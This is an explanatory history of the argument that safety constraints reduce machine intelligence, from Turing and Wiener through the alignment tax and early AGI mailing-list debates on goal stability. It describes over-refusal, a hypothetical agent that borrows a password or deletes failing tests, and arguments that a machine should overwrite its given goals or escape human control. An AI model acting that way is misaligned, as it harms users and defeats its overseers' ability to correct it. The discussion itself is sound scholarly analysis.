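# Do Safety Constraints Limit Machine Intelligence? The History and Testing of an Argument

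## What the argument claims and what counts as a constraint

The argument is that a machine cannot be both reliably safe and fully intelligent, because whatever makes it safe also removes something intelligence needs. People have made this argument since the first years of electronic computing. Early versions were about machines that obey, later ones were about machines with fixed goals, and the most familiar version today is about chatbots that refuse requests. Other writers have applied the same reasoning to creativity and to how fast companies develop AI. In this debate, a constraint is any deliberate limit on what an AI system may learn, pursue, say or do, or on how people develop it.

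In its simplest form, the argument has two premises. The first is that making a machine safe means ruling out some of its possible thoughts, goals or actions. The second is that intelligence is the ability to find the best answer among all possible ones. The conclusion is that each safety measure reduces the machine's intelligence. In the stronger versions, a machine safe enough to trust would be too limited to be of much use.

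Stated that loosely, the argument covers disputes that have little to do with each other. Suppose one critic complains that a chatbot won't explain how explosives work, and another that a company spent a year on safety tests while a rival caught up. Both would agree that safety holds intelligence back, but giving the chatbot a chemistry exam would help settle only the first complaint.

### What a constraint can limit

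Some limits apply before a machine has learned anything, because the designers of a learning program choose which patterns it can represent. A program that fits only straight lines will never fit a curve. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of the convolutional network, a design widely used for images. Engineers start from a general neural network, remove some of its adjustable numbers and force others to share a value, so that the network handles a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. They impose such limits mostly for accuracy and efficiency rather than safety, but an argument about limits in general has to cover them too.

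Designers can also limit a system's goals. One proposal, impact regularization, would make an AI system avoid large effects on the world. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, guessed that such a system would be a poor adviser in a struggle between great powers, where useful advice has large effects, but would still be competitive in an ordinary economy. If so, how much the limit hinders a system depends heavily on its job.

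Developers can also intervene in the training data, by leaving out dangerous material or adding material that steers the system. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes mixing synthetic text into the ordinary training data, with no obvious need to filter the rest, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

Limits on outputs and actions apply once the system is in use. An output limit stops a chatbot from giving certain answers, even when it has the knowledge to give them. Action limits apply to agents, which are systems that run programs, send messages or spend money. For example, the operator may withhold a password or require a person's approval before any payment. Limits on the pace of development, such as compulsory tests before release or a pause in training larger models, restrict the developers without changing the machine.

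### What "intelligence" can mean

Capability is what a model can do when nothing stops it from trying. Delivered performance is what a user gets from the model after refusals and filters. A chatbot that could pass a medical exam but declines every question about drugs has high capability but, for a nurse, low delivered performance. Speed of progress is how soon a company or a whole field produces more capable systems.

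Kokotajlo similarly distinguished three ways an AI system can be competitive with its rivals: in performance, cost, or date. A system is competitive in date if its makers can have it ready no later than rival systems. He imagined a race in which the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owners win outright. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but arrives 100 days late, loses that race, though the delay would hardly matter in a slow economic contest.

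A pause in development can slow progress a great deal without making any existing model less capable. A filter on answers can ruin a product for some users, but it leaves the underlying model's capability unchanged. Training a model to behave safely is harder to classify, because it changes the model itself and could in principle reduce its capability as well as its willingness to answer.

### The best choice from a smaller set

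The part of the argument that is certainly true is a short piece of mathematics. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, use the word policy for a rule that determines how a system acts in each situation. Write Π for the set of all policies open to the system and J(π) for the score that policy π can expect to earn. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out the usual way to add safety: each policy also runs up costs, and the designer puts a ceiling on each cost. The policies that stay under every ceiling form a smaller set, which *CSPO* (2026) writes as Π_safe. Then

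$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

The proof is that every policy in the safe set is also in the larger set, so the best policy in the larger set is at least as good as the best safe policy. The two are equally good exactly when the safe set contains one of the larger set's best policies.

In a hypothetical example, an agent's job is to make a faulty program pass its tests, and only four policies exist. The scores are invented.

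| Policy | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finds the fault and repairs it, using only the files it received | 80 |
| B | Does the same, but asks a person to approve each step | 70 |
| C | Uses a colleague's password to copy a finished repair | 95 |
| D | Deletes the tests that fail | 40 |

With no rules, the best available score is 95, from policy C. A rule against deleting tests removes D but leaves the best score at 95. A rule against using other people's passwords removes C, which lowers the best score by 15 points to 80. If the agent must instead ask for approval at each step, only B remains, and the best score is 70, 25 points lower than with no rules. Adding the password rule to the approval rule has no further effect, because the approval rule already excludes C. Together, the two rules therefore lower the best score by 25 points, which is less than the sum of their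 separate effects.

So a constraint can never raise the best available score, but it can leave that score unchanged or lower it by any amount. The size of the loss depends on whether the constraint forbids the good policies, which general reasoning alone can't determine.

How much the password rule lowers the best available score also depends on who does the scoring. If the program's owner considers borrowing the password a serious breach and lowers C's score to 10, A becomes the best of all four policies, and the rule doesn't lower the best score at all. Many disagreements about how much safety limits performance are about whether a policy like C deserves a score like 95.

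The scores also describe the best available policy, which training may not find. If training without rules settles on D, because deleting tests is the easiest way to make failures disappear, the agent scores 40. If a rule forbids deletion, the same training might settle on A and score 80. The agent's score would double, but the inequality would still hold because the best available score hasn't changed.

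*Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a limit on actions must hold at every step, a designer can restate it as a smaller set of permitted actions in each situation. The agent then faces an ordinary problem with no separate constraint, much as a chess player treats the rule that rooks can't move diagonally as part of the game. It is then partly a matter of description whether we call the agent limited or say it has a different task.

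### Why a learner needs some limit

Learning theory suggests the opposite. Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a program cannot learn without an inductive bias, which is any basis for choosing one generalization over another besides fit to the examples already seen. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) treats Mitchell's paper as a forerunner of the "no free lunch" theorems.

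Suppose mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features, making eight kinds, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. There are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for telling them apart. A learner with no bias treats all 256 as equally plausible. After it has seen five kinds with their labels, eight rules remain. For each unseen kind, four of those rules classify it as edible and four as poisonous, so the five examples have taught the learner nothing about the other three kinds. A learner that considers only rules about a single feature starts with six candidates, and a few examples may be enough to settle on one, but it will be wrong if the true rule involves two features.

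The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every learner has the same average accuracy if all conceivable learning problems count equally. The paper adds that real problems are unrepresentative because their data are far more regular than random data, and that neural networks also favor regular patterns. One broad preference for simplicity can therefore work in many fields, without a bias tailored to each.

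The standard illustration is curve fitting. Take ten points at x = 1, 2, and so on up to 10, where the true relation is y = x and each measurement is off by 0.1, alternately too low and too high: 0.9, 2.1, 2.9, 4.1 and so on. A straight line has two adjustable numbers. The best-fitting line misses every point by roughly 0.1, and at x = 11 it predicts 11.03, close to the true value of 11. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten adjustable numbers, enough to pass exactly through all ten points, but at x = 11 it predicts 113.3. It also goes wrong between the points, giving about 2.98 at x = 1.5. (Alternating errors are the worst case for the polynomial, and random errors would usually do less damage.) The class of ninth-degree polynomials contains every straight line, including the true one, so the more flexible learner could have produced the right answer but fitted the noise instead.

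The two results are consistent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the classical theory, which splits a learner's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best hypothesis in the class the learner may use. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a different hypothesis in that class because the data are limited. Shrinking the class cannot lower the approximation error, which is the same inequality as the one for policies, with errors in place of scores. But a smaller class also tends to lower the estimation error, and with ten noisy points this reduction is much larger than the rise in approximation error.

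Learners do not necessarily need outright prohibitions. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which researchers replaced the labels in a set of images with random ones. Large neural networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, so the range of hypotheses open to them was enormous. Yet the same networks did well on new images when trained with the true labels. Wilson explains this by arguing that learners need only a preference among hypotheses. He fitted fifteenth-degree polynomials with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that the program uses higher powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. These polynomials matched or beat both second-degree polynomials and unpenalized fifteenth-degree ones at every amount of data he tried. When the points lie on a line, a polynomial with this sort of penalty settles on that line.

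Wilson thinks that long-established theorems account for this behavior. Sterkenburg and colleagues are unconvinced by explanations based on the simplicity of individual models, because how simple a model looks depends on the language used to describe it. They also know of no theorem linking such simplicity to success on new data. All of these researchers accept that some bias is necessary.

That is enough to refute the premise that every limit reduces intelligence, but it is not evidence that safety rules make a model more intelligent. A bias helps when it suits the data, and people don't choose safety rules, such as the rule against explaining explosives, for how well they fit the facts of chemistry or any other subject.

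### How a language model acquires its constraints

Most current disputes concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Companies build these models in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so it may follow a question with more questions. Jan Leike writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that such models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you".

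Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may follow. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers the second model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without the second model.

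Safety training also happens during post-training, with examples and comparisons that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. Many companies add safety classifiers, separate models that read the user's request or the assistant's answer and can block it. A classifier doesn't change the language model, so it can reduce delivered performance but not capability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, note that such external guards also add delay and make the system more complicated.

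Refusals learned in post-training are less clear-cut, since the same training might have erased knowledge. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined this for cultural knowledge in 26 models. Base models almost never refused, while most of the aligned models refused the most sensitive questions more often than milder ones. But on the sensitive questions that the models did answer, the mean accuracy score rose from about 0.48 for base models to about 0.66 for fully instruction-tuned ones. This suggests that the knowledge survived and the models were withholding it, although a model that declines the hardest questions will also look more accurate on the rest.

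### The alignment tax

Researchers use the terms *alignment tax* and *safety tax* for what is given up to make an AI system safe. Wiktionary's entry on *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. He credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. For a trained model, Sun and colleagues define the tax as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score on the same tests afterward. A model that falls from 70 to 66 has a tax of 4 points, and one that rises from 70 to 73 has a tax of minus 3. Leike reports that alignment training does sometimes raise scores.

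A negative tax is consistent with the inequality for policies, because the inequality compares the best possible policies with and without a rule, whereas the tax compares two trained models, neither of which is likely to be the best possible. For the same reason, a positive tax need not be inherent to safety. Sun and colleagues attribute part of it to interference, in which the adjustments that make a model safer also disturb parts of the network that support its general skills. They list other possible causes, including poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals, which better engineering might remove.

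The starting point also matters. Their formula starts from the pretrained model, and subtracting from that model mixes the effects of learning to be helpful with those of learning to be safe. Their experiments start instead from two models, from the Qwen and Llama families, that had already been post-trained as assistants, which comes closer to isolating the effects of safety.

Lost test points are only one way to measure the alignment tax. Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing the safer model needs to recover its old score. If it always needs two attempts instead of one, the tax is 100 percent. He separately counts the money and labor that alignment takes, and the delay before release. At OpenAI, where he worked, the post-training steps took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three for a new model. The money, labor and delay raise the cost of development and slow progress,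 even if the model loses no points on any test.

The cost also need not be spread evenly across actions. The Effective Altruism Forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* describes a safety check that makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to only one action in a thousand. The whole system then costs roughly 10 percent more to run.

Some definitions of the safety tax assume the point in dispute. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax to mean that training a model on safety data will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead treats it as a family of possible trade-offs, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming a loss. The subtraction formula fits that advice because its result can be positive, zero or negative.

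## Obedience against intelligence: Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The oldest version of the argument is about obedience. In February 1947 the British mathematician Alan Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed but nobody had built. Jack Copeland, who reprinted the text in *The Essential Turing* (2004), describes it as the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing granted that engineers at first meant to treat computers "as slaves". They would give the machine only jobs that someone had thought out in detail, so that the user always understood in principle what it was doing. He then asked whether people must always use computers this way.

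### Turing on infallible machines

His alternative was a machine that could rewrite its own instructions. After running for a while, such a machine might have changed them beyond recognition and still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps getting the results its makers first wanted but more efficiently. Its makers wouldn't have foreseen these changes. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who has learned much from his master and added much more himself, and he felt obliged to call it intelligent. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He thought it would probably be easy to write fixed instructions that beat an average chess player, but he didn't consider that very significant.

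He then took up an objection from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable, so any machine built to do this must sometimes fail to give an answer. A human mathematician, according to the objection, would search for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

A machine could search for a proof of a formula by listing all possible proofs, shortest first, and checking each in turn. If the formula has a proof, the machine eventually finds it. If not, the machine runs forever, and an onlooker can't tell whether it is about to succeed. Its designer could make it answer "unprovable" after a million attempts, but that answer would be wrong whenever the first proof comes later in the list. The theorem rules out a machine that always answers and is never wrong.

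Turing replied by asking for "fair play" for machines. Human mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people give them another chance. If a machine may also make occasional mistakes, the theorem no longer counts against it. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems do not determine how much intelligence a machine can show if it is not expected to be infallible.

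For a similar reason, learning requires the freedom to make mistakes. A machine that may act only when it is certain to be right can't try an unfamiliar method to find out whether it works. Turing also wanted the machine to have contact with people, so that it could adapt to their standards. He suggested chess, where the opponent's moves provide that contact automatically.

None of this counts against safety rules in general. Infallibility here means always answering and always being right, and few safety rules demand that. A machine forbidden to delete files can still make mistakes in logic. A machine can also make mistakes without passing them on. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, so a machine can guess freely while it searches and report only the proofs that pass the check. It will sometimes have nothing to report, but it will never report a faulty proof.

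### Wiener's slave

Turing mentioned slavery to describe how people used computers in 1947. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, thought that the arrangement could not last. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, began with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred that a machine must always remain open to human interference. Wiener rejected the belief and the inference. His argument runs roughly as follows:

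1. People want a machine to be intelligent, so that it can help them with their tasks.
2. They also want it to be subservient, so that they can step in and change what it does.
3. A learning machine develops strategies that its designer did not choose and may not follow.
4. It also acts faster than people can judge what it is doing.
5. People can correct a machine only if they know, while there is still time, that something needs correcting.

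He concluded that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

Wiener's evidence that machines develop their own strategies came from game-playing programs. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to features such as captured pieces and freedom of movement, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out which weights would have best fitted the games it won, then continues with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them at checkers.

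On speed, he conceded that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they might do so too late, as when a driver reacts only after the car has hit a wall. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient can't stand up, even though his muscles may work normally, because he gets no feedback from them about his position. Similarly, an off switch is little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it.

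Wiener also offered a historical analogy in which a clever Greek philosopher, the slave of a less intelligent Roman, must often have dominated his master's actions. The Greek had wishes of his own, but the five steps don't require a machine to have any, as Wiener's other examples show. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that follows its instructions exactly and bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

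The slave fails by putting his own wishes in place of his master's, and the factory fails by following its owner's orders too literally. More intelligence would make the slave harder to control, but it might improve the factory, because a more intelligent system could work out that the owner didn't want a warehouse full of unsold bottles. To act on that, it would have to depart from its literal orders. So intelligence can conflict with obedience to a person's words while helping a machine do what that person wants.

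The word "complete" also limits Wiener's conclusion. He argues that people can't have both complete obedience and complete intelligence in a machine, which leaves open how much of each they can have together. A machine might be far more intelligent than any that existed in 1960 and still follow nearly every order.

### A warning, and the opposite use of it

If a machine can't be both completely subservient and completely intelligent, people must give up some subservience or some intelligence. Wiener used this conflict to argue for caution. He wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. Where people can't interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire.

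His most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. It would have to learn from war games, since enough real wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener closed by rejecting the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness".

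Researchers who work on AI risk have read him the same way. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes his remark about purposes as an early statement of how difficult it is to match machines' aims to human values. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's risks to society, lists the article among the early warnings, alongside two by Turing from 1951.

Later writers, who claimed that adaptive systems outgrow any fixed goal, used a similar conflict between control and intelligence to argue against constraints. They reasoned that if developers can't have both, they should give up control. But the conflict alone doesn't show which one to give up. That depends on whether a less intelligent machine or a less controllable one would be worse, and Wiener, with nuclear war in mind, thought the less controllable one would be.

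### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, had written the best-known checkers program of the kind Wiener described, but he disagreed with Wiener about what it meant. *Science* published his refutation on September 16, 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage, where Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He held that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, a belief Wiener had rejected at the start of his article. In Samuel's view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

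Samuel included the subsidiary intentions to account for learning. Suppose a programmer wants a program to win, and the program learns from many games to keep its back row defended. On Samuel's account, the programmer is the source of both aims, even if he never thought of defending the back row.

Samuel (1962) called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported in *Fortune* that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them. He still held that no machine could do so until a person had shown it how. He reasoned that people would remain superior to machines because showing a machine how takes greater understanding than the machine has.

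Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of people. He guessed that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because too little was known about how the brain's cells connect. He also expected people's control over any such machine to grow with their understanding of it.

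That assumes people must understand a machine's workings to build it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had already wanted his definition of a machine to include those that work even though their makers can't satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods. Today's language models fit that description well. Their developers design the network and its training, but training sets the strengths of the connections, and nobody can yet explain in detail what most of them do.

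### A program that beats its author

Both men could point to the same program, the checkers player Samuel had described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position. He didn't tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether a feature was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours of machine play, it could play better than he could.

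In a simplified, invented example, the program scores each move by adding 10 points for every piece it wins and 1 point for every extra move it will have available next turn. After many games, it learns to raise the weight on available moves from 1 to 2.

| Move | Pieces won | Change in available moves | Score before learning | Score after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | +4 | 4 | 8 |
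| Z (illegal) | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Before learning, the program plays X. Afterward it plays Y, although its author never told it to value freedom of movement over a captured piece. It never plays Z, because it considers only legal moves.

Wiener was right that a program can surpass its author with a strategy the author did not choose. He also wrote that such programs escape "the completely effective control" of their makers. That is true if control means predicting or choosing each move. But Samuel could still stop or rewrite his checkers program, and its only objective was to win the game.

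Samuel was right that the program's success didn't show that it had a will. According to Burck, he attributed its victories to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it finish in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. But this explanation supports Wiener's premise about speed, because a supervisor who needs years to check the reasons for a move can't do it during the game. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the programmer's rules, then the bankruptcy of the bottle factory's owner was also put in. The principle is then true of any program that works as written, including the ones Wiener feared.

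Samuel's program could beat him, but it was not a master. It became famous for winning a game against a player named Nealey, but *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, an analysis that draws on the later checkers program Chinook, found serious blunders on both sides. Samuel's program threw away a winning position, and Nealey then missed the chance to draw. The program had learned a great deal and still made mistakes, as Turing would have expected.

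### Obedience and restraint

Wiener's slave analogy is about obedience, which means doing what someone orders. Many of the constraints people now put on AI systems are instead restraints, or limits that apply whatever the orders are.

In checkers, obeying the owner's every decision and obeying the rules have very different effects on how well a program can play. If Samuel had dictated every move, the program would have played exactly as well as he did. A machine that takes every decision from its owner can't decide better than its owner. In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener noted that constraints restrict a game-playing machine to legal moves at every stage, and that it then chooses among them by some standard of good play. Samuel's program learned to beat him while playing only legal moves.

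A machine can also be obedient without being restrained. The bottle factory followed its order, and a cap on unsold stock would have saved its owner even if he understood nothing about how the factory planned production. A chatbot that declines a user's request because of a rule its developer set is restrained but disobeys the user. The user's complaint is that the machine obeys too little, so Wiener's conflict between intelligence and subservience doesn't directly support that complaint.

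Checkers makes restraint look easier than it is because its rules are short and complete, and the program can check every move against them. Outside games, someone has to think of the right limit in advance. For example, the owner who forgot to specify when his factory should stop might also have forgotten to cap its stock.

### Which premises people could test in 1960

Samuel's experiments showed that a program could outplay its author, and neither he nor Wiener disputed this. People could also judge whether the program's strategies were original by playing against it, and Wiener relied on reports from those who had.

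Wiener's argument about speed could be only partly tested. Anyone could time a computer's calculations, but a game of checkers couldn't show whether a supervisor would step in too late at a factory or in a war, because the game does no damage and its players can study it afterward for as long as they like. Wiener could illustrate this danger only with imagined cases and fables, such as the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns.

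No one had evidence on whether machines become less subservient as they become more intelligent. Testing this would have required several machines of different abilities, each able to follow or disobey an order, and a record of what each one did. Samuel's program received no orders during play that it could have resisted. Experiments could not test his claim that machines have no will either, because he traced whatever a working program did back to its programmer.

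Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, later called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", since computers had contributed so much to human progress. He was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener himself had denied that machines posed the dangers of an independent will. Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm then partly because he wrongly believed that computers would always be severely limited. But the usefulness of computers up to 1981 was weak evidence against Wiener's 1960 warning, because few of them learned from experience and even fewer controlled anything that people could not stop in time.

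## Fixed goals against adaptive minds: the AGI mailing lists

Samuel had argued that a machine's apparent aims come from its programmer. Around 2000, people hoping to build machines smarter than themselves began asking how long those aims would last in a program that could rewrite its own code. Some concluded that a mind that could learn without limit would outgrow any goal its makers gave it. If so, designers could keep the goal fixed only by stopping the mind from learning. Much of this debate took place on public mailing lists, whose dated messages are archived.

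### The lists and their members

Extropians, the oldest of the lists, attracted enthusiasts for radical future technology. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that they liked to discuss spectacular inventions, futuristic science and "anarchocapitalistic ethics". The message, dated April 5, announced a smaller list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, probably driven by superhuman AI, advances too fast for people to follow. The new list's rules excluded ethics and morality and directed discussion of them to Extropians.

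Both subjects were welcome on SL4, another list that Yudkowsky started. The name stands for Shock Level Four, his label for the most startling ideas about the future. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 message to February 6, 2000, and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, to that July. A former member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that an important topic was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky argued it would be dangerous. In a February 8 message, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. The former member remembers the list dying down after a couple of years, but people were still arguing there about the motivation of AI systems in October 2005.

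Another list, devoted to AGI and run by the researcher Ben Goertzel, existed by May 2003. Goertzel also helped popularize the term "AGI". He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he had wanted to call a book of papers *Real AI* but thought the title too provocative, and that Shane Legg had suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase. According to Goertzel, many AI researchers also wanted to build AGI but hid this to protect their reputations. He helped organize a workshop for them in Bethesda in 2006 and annual conferences from 2008.

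Several members were trying to build such a machine. Goertzel was working on a system named Novamente. On December 13, Voss (2002) posted *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* to Extropians, looking for one or two people to help train and test his company's AGI in Los Angeles. The pay was mostly "equity and satisfaction". Nobody had a finished AGI, so the members argued from theory, analogy and a little experience with prototypes.

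### A conscience that is the machine

Yudkowsky wanted a learning machine to have one top goal, Friendliness, which meant roughly being good to people. In 2000 he wrote to the Extropians mailing list that he worried most of what the machine learned would be unrelated to that goal. The best way to play chess, for example, is the same for a friendly machine as for a hostile one. The machine might become sophisticated about its lesser goals while its idea of Friendliness stayed simple and brittle, and a later version might then put the lesser goals first.

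On September 28, Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI*, replied that this was "a feature, not a bug". Dan Fabulich wanted the machine to work out its own goals. If it concluded that the meaning of life was something else, it should be able to overwrite Friendliness. (The physicist David Deutsch later built a related argument on creativity.)

The next June, Yudkowsky published a near-book-length plan, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He rejected any solution that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long term. He also accepted much of the case against restraints. If programmers add a rule that conflicts with the rest of the machine's goals, he argued, they need inhibitions to protect the rule, more inhibitions to protect those, and still more to cut short any line of thought that might lead around them. Every sign of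 ability becomes a danger, so the programmers come to prefer a stupid machine, a situation he called the Adversarial Swamp.

Yudkowsky's solution was to make safety the thing the machine wants. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. The machine would value a lesser goal only because it predicted that the goal would serve Friendliness. Someone building a tower of blocks doesn't pull out the bottom block to finish the top, because they only want another block in order to have a tower. In the same way, the machine would be curious only as far as curiosity helped it to be Friendly. Yudkowsky would let the machine rewrite its own goals and rely on it not to want bad ones, much as Gandhi was free to become evil but had no reason to.

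People often told Yudkowsky that a machine able to edit its own code would delete any constraint. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, an essay online by June 2008, he asked where that decision would come from. The objection assumes that the machine has natural impulses and that a conscience holds them back. But a program's only impulses are those that follow from its code and its experience. "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI," he wrote. Programmers also cannot free a mind by imposing nothing on it, because a computer chip told to do whatever it wants does nothing.

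This is a good reply to the view that goals burden an otherwise free intelligence. A machine needs some way of choosing between actions, and choosing kindly need not make it less intelligent than choosing cruelly. But the reply doesn't show that anyone can write such a conscience, or that it would survive what the machine learns later. It also applies less well to constraints that engineers add afterward. A safety classifier attached to a finished chatbot, for example, is the kind of separate module that Yudkowsky said a Friendly AI would not have.

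### Whether the goal survives rewriting

Goertzel praised Yudkowsky's plan when it appeared and publicly attacked the Singularity Institute in 2010, but his technical doubts came early. On March 8, Goertzel (2002) posted part of a draft book to SL4 under the title *Novamente goal system*. Novamente stored its knowledge in a network of nodes and links, and one node represented the goal of maximizing Friendliness. The system had no built-in ranking of goals, but Goertzel could approximate Yudkowsky's ranking by constantly feeding activation to the Friendliness node and encouraging the system to treat other goals as subgoals of it. He wasn't convinced that the ranking would last.

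Goertzel's worry applies even to a machine that sincerely tries to stay Friendly while it improves itself. If it makes a small mistake that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will use that poorer judgment to check its next change, and may make things worse again. Yudkowsky had argued that a machine whose chief goal is Friendliness would choose only Friendly changes, but Goertzel's point was that it has to rely on its own beliefs about which changes are Friendly.

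Whether the mistakes add up to a large loss depends on how fast they shrink. In an invented example where each rewrite preserves 99.9 percent of the machine's accuracy about Friendliness, only about 37 percent remains after 1,000 rewrites. But if the loss starts at 0.1 percent and halves with every rewrite, because the machine is getting better at rewriting, the total loss never exceeds 0.2 percent. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky expected a machine that could redesign itself to make almost no such errors, but Goertzel was less confident of this.

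One possible safeguard is to give the machine a second goal of never changing its concept of Friendliness. Goertzel thought this would be very hard to ensure, because a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all the others. A machine could keep the words "make people happy" while its idea of happiness changed. He suggested that constant contact with friendly humans might keep the concept stable, since people who often talk to each other tend to keep the same definitions. He didn't think this was sure to work either.

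By May, Goertzel was comparing goal stability to the weather, where the discovery of chaos had overturned theorists' intuitions about stability. He expected the real study of goal stability to begin only when researchers had AIs of about "chimp intelligence" to experiment with. On May 3, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: supergoal stability*, objected to treating a mind that makes choices as a "complex nonlinear dynamical system". He argued that anyone who saw self-improvement as random drift would overlook the forces that make it more than that. He was right that a machine that checks its changes isn't drifting at random, but the machine in Goertzel's example did check its changes and went wrong because its judgment was faulty.

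Later that month Goertzel (2002), in the essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, objected to the ranking itself. Yudkowsky had put a concrete value, being good to humans, at the top, above more general ones. Goertzel expected self-modification to overturn that order before long. He believed that intelligence "is all about fluidity and self-organization" and cannot work by applying fixed rules. He also proposed that minds tend to settle into what he called a dual network, in which abstract ideas sit above concrete ones and largely control them.

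He preferred to put very general values at the top, such as creating new patterns, keeping a diverse set of them and preserving those that had proved valuable. Programmers could define these mathematically and wire them into a part of Novamente that registered pleasure. Life and happiness were harder to build in as values, because a young machine has no concept of happiness for programmers to link to pleasure. People would have to teach it those values. He guessed that the general values would probably survive many rewrites and that the taught ones had "at least a prayer".

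Goertzel, then, wanted a machine with built-in values. He expected some of those values to last longer than others, but not the ones that protect people. A machine devoted to new and varied patterns might keep that goal forever and have no interest in humans. Goertzel warned that a machine could become superhumanly intelligent without learning to tell whether a person was happy.

His team's practical experience was slight, but it also favored a concrete goal. The early prototypes needed a direct goal of keeping themselves healthy, so that they would treat running out of memory as bad without first having to work out why it mattered.

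### Learned values and weak constraints

Bill Hibbard, of the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin, agreed that fixed instructions couldn't produce intelligence. On October 23, he defended the claim on SL4 that machines must learn intelligent behavior through reinforcement, as brains do (Hibbard, 2002, *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*). Another member, James Rogers, objected that people plainly can program intelligent behavior. Hibbard admitted that "cannot" might have been too absolute, but stood by the claim for practical purposes.

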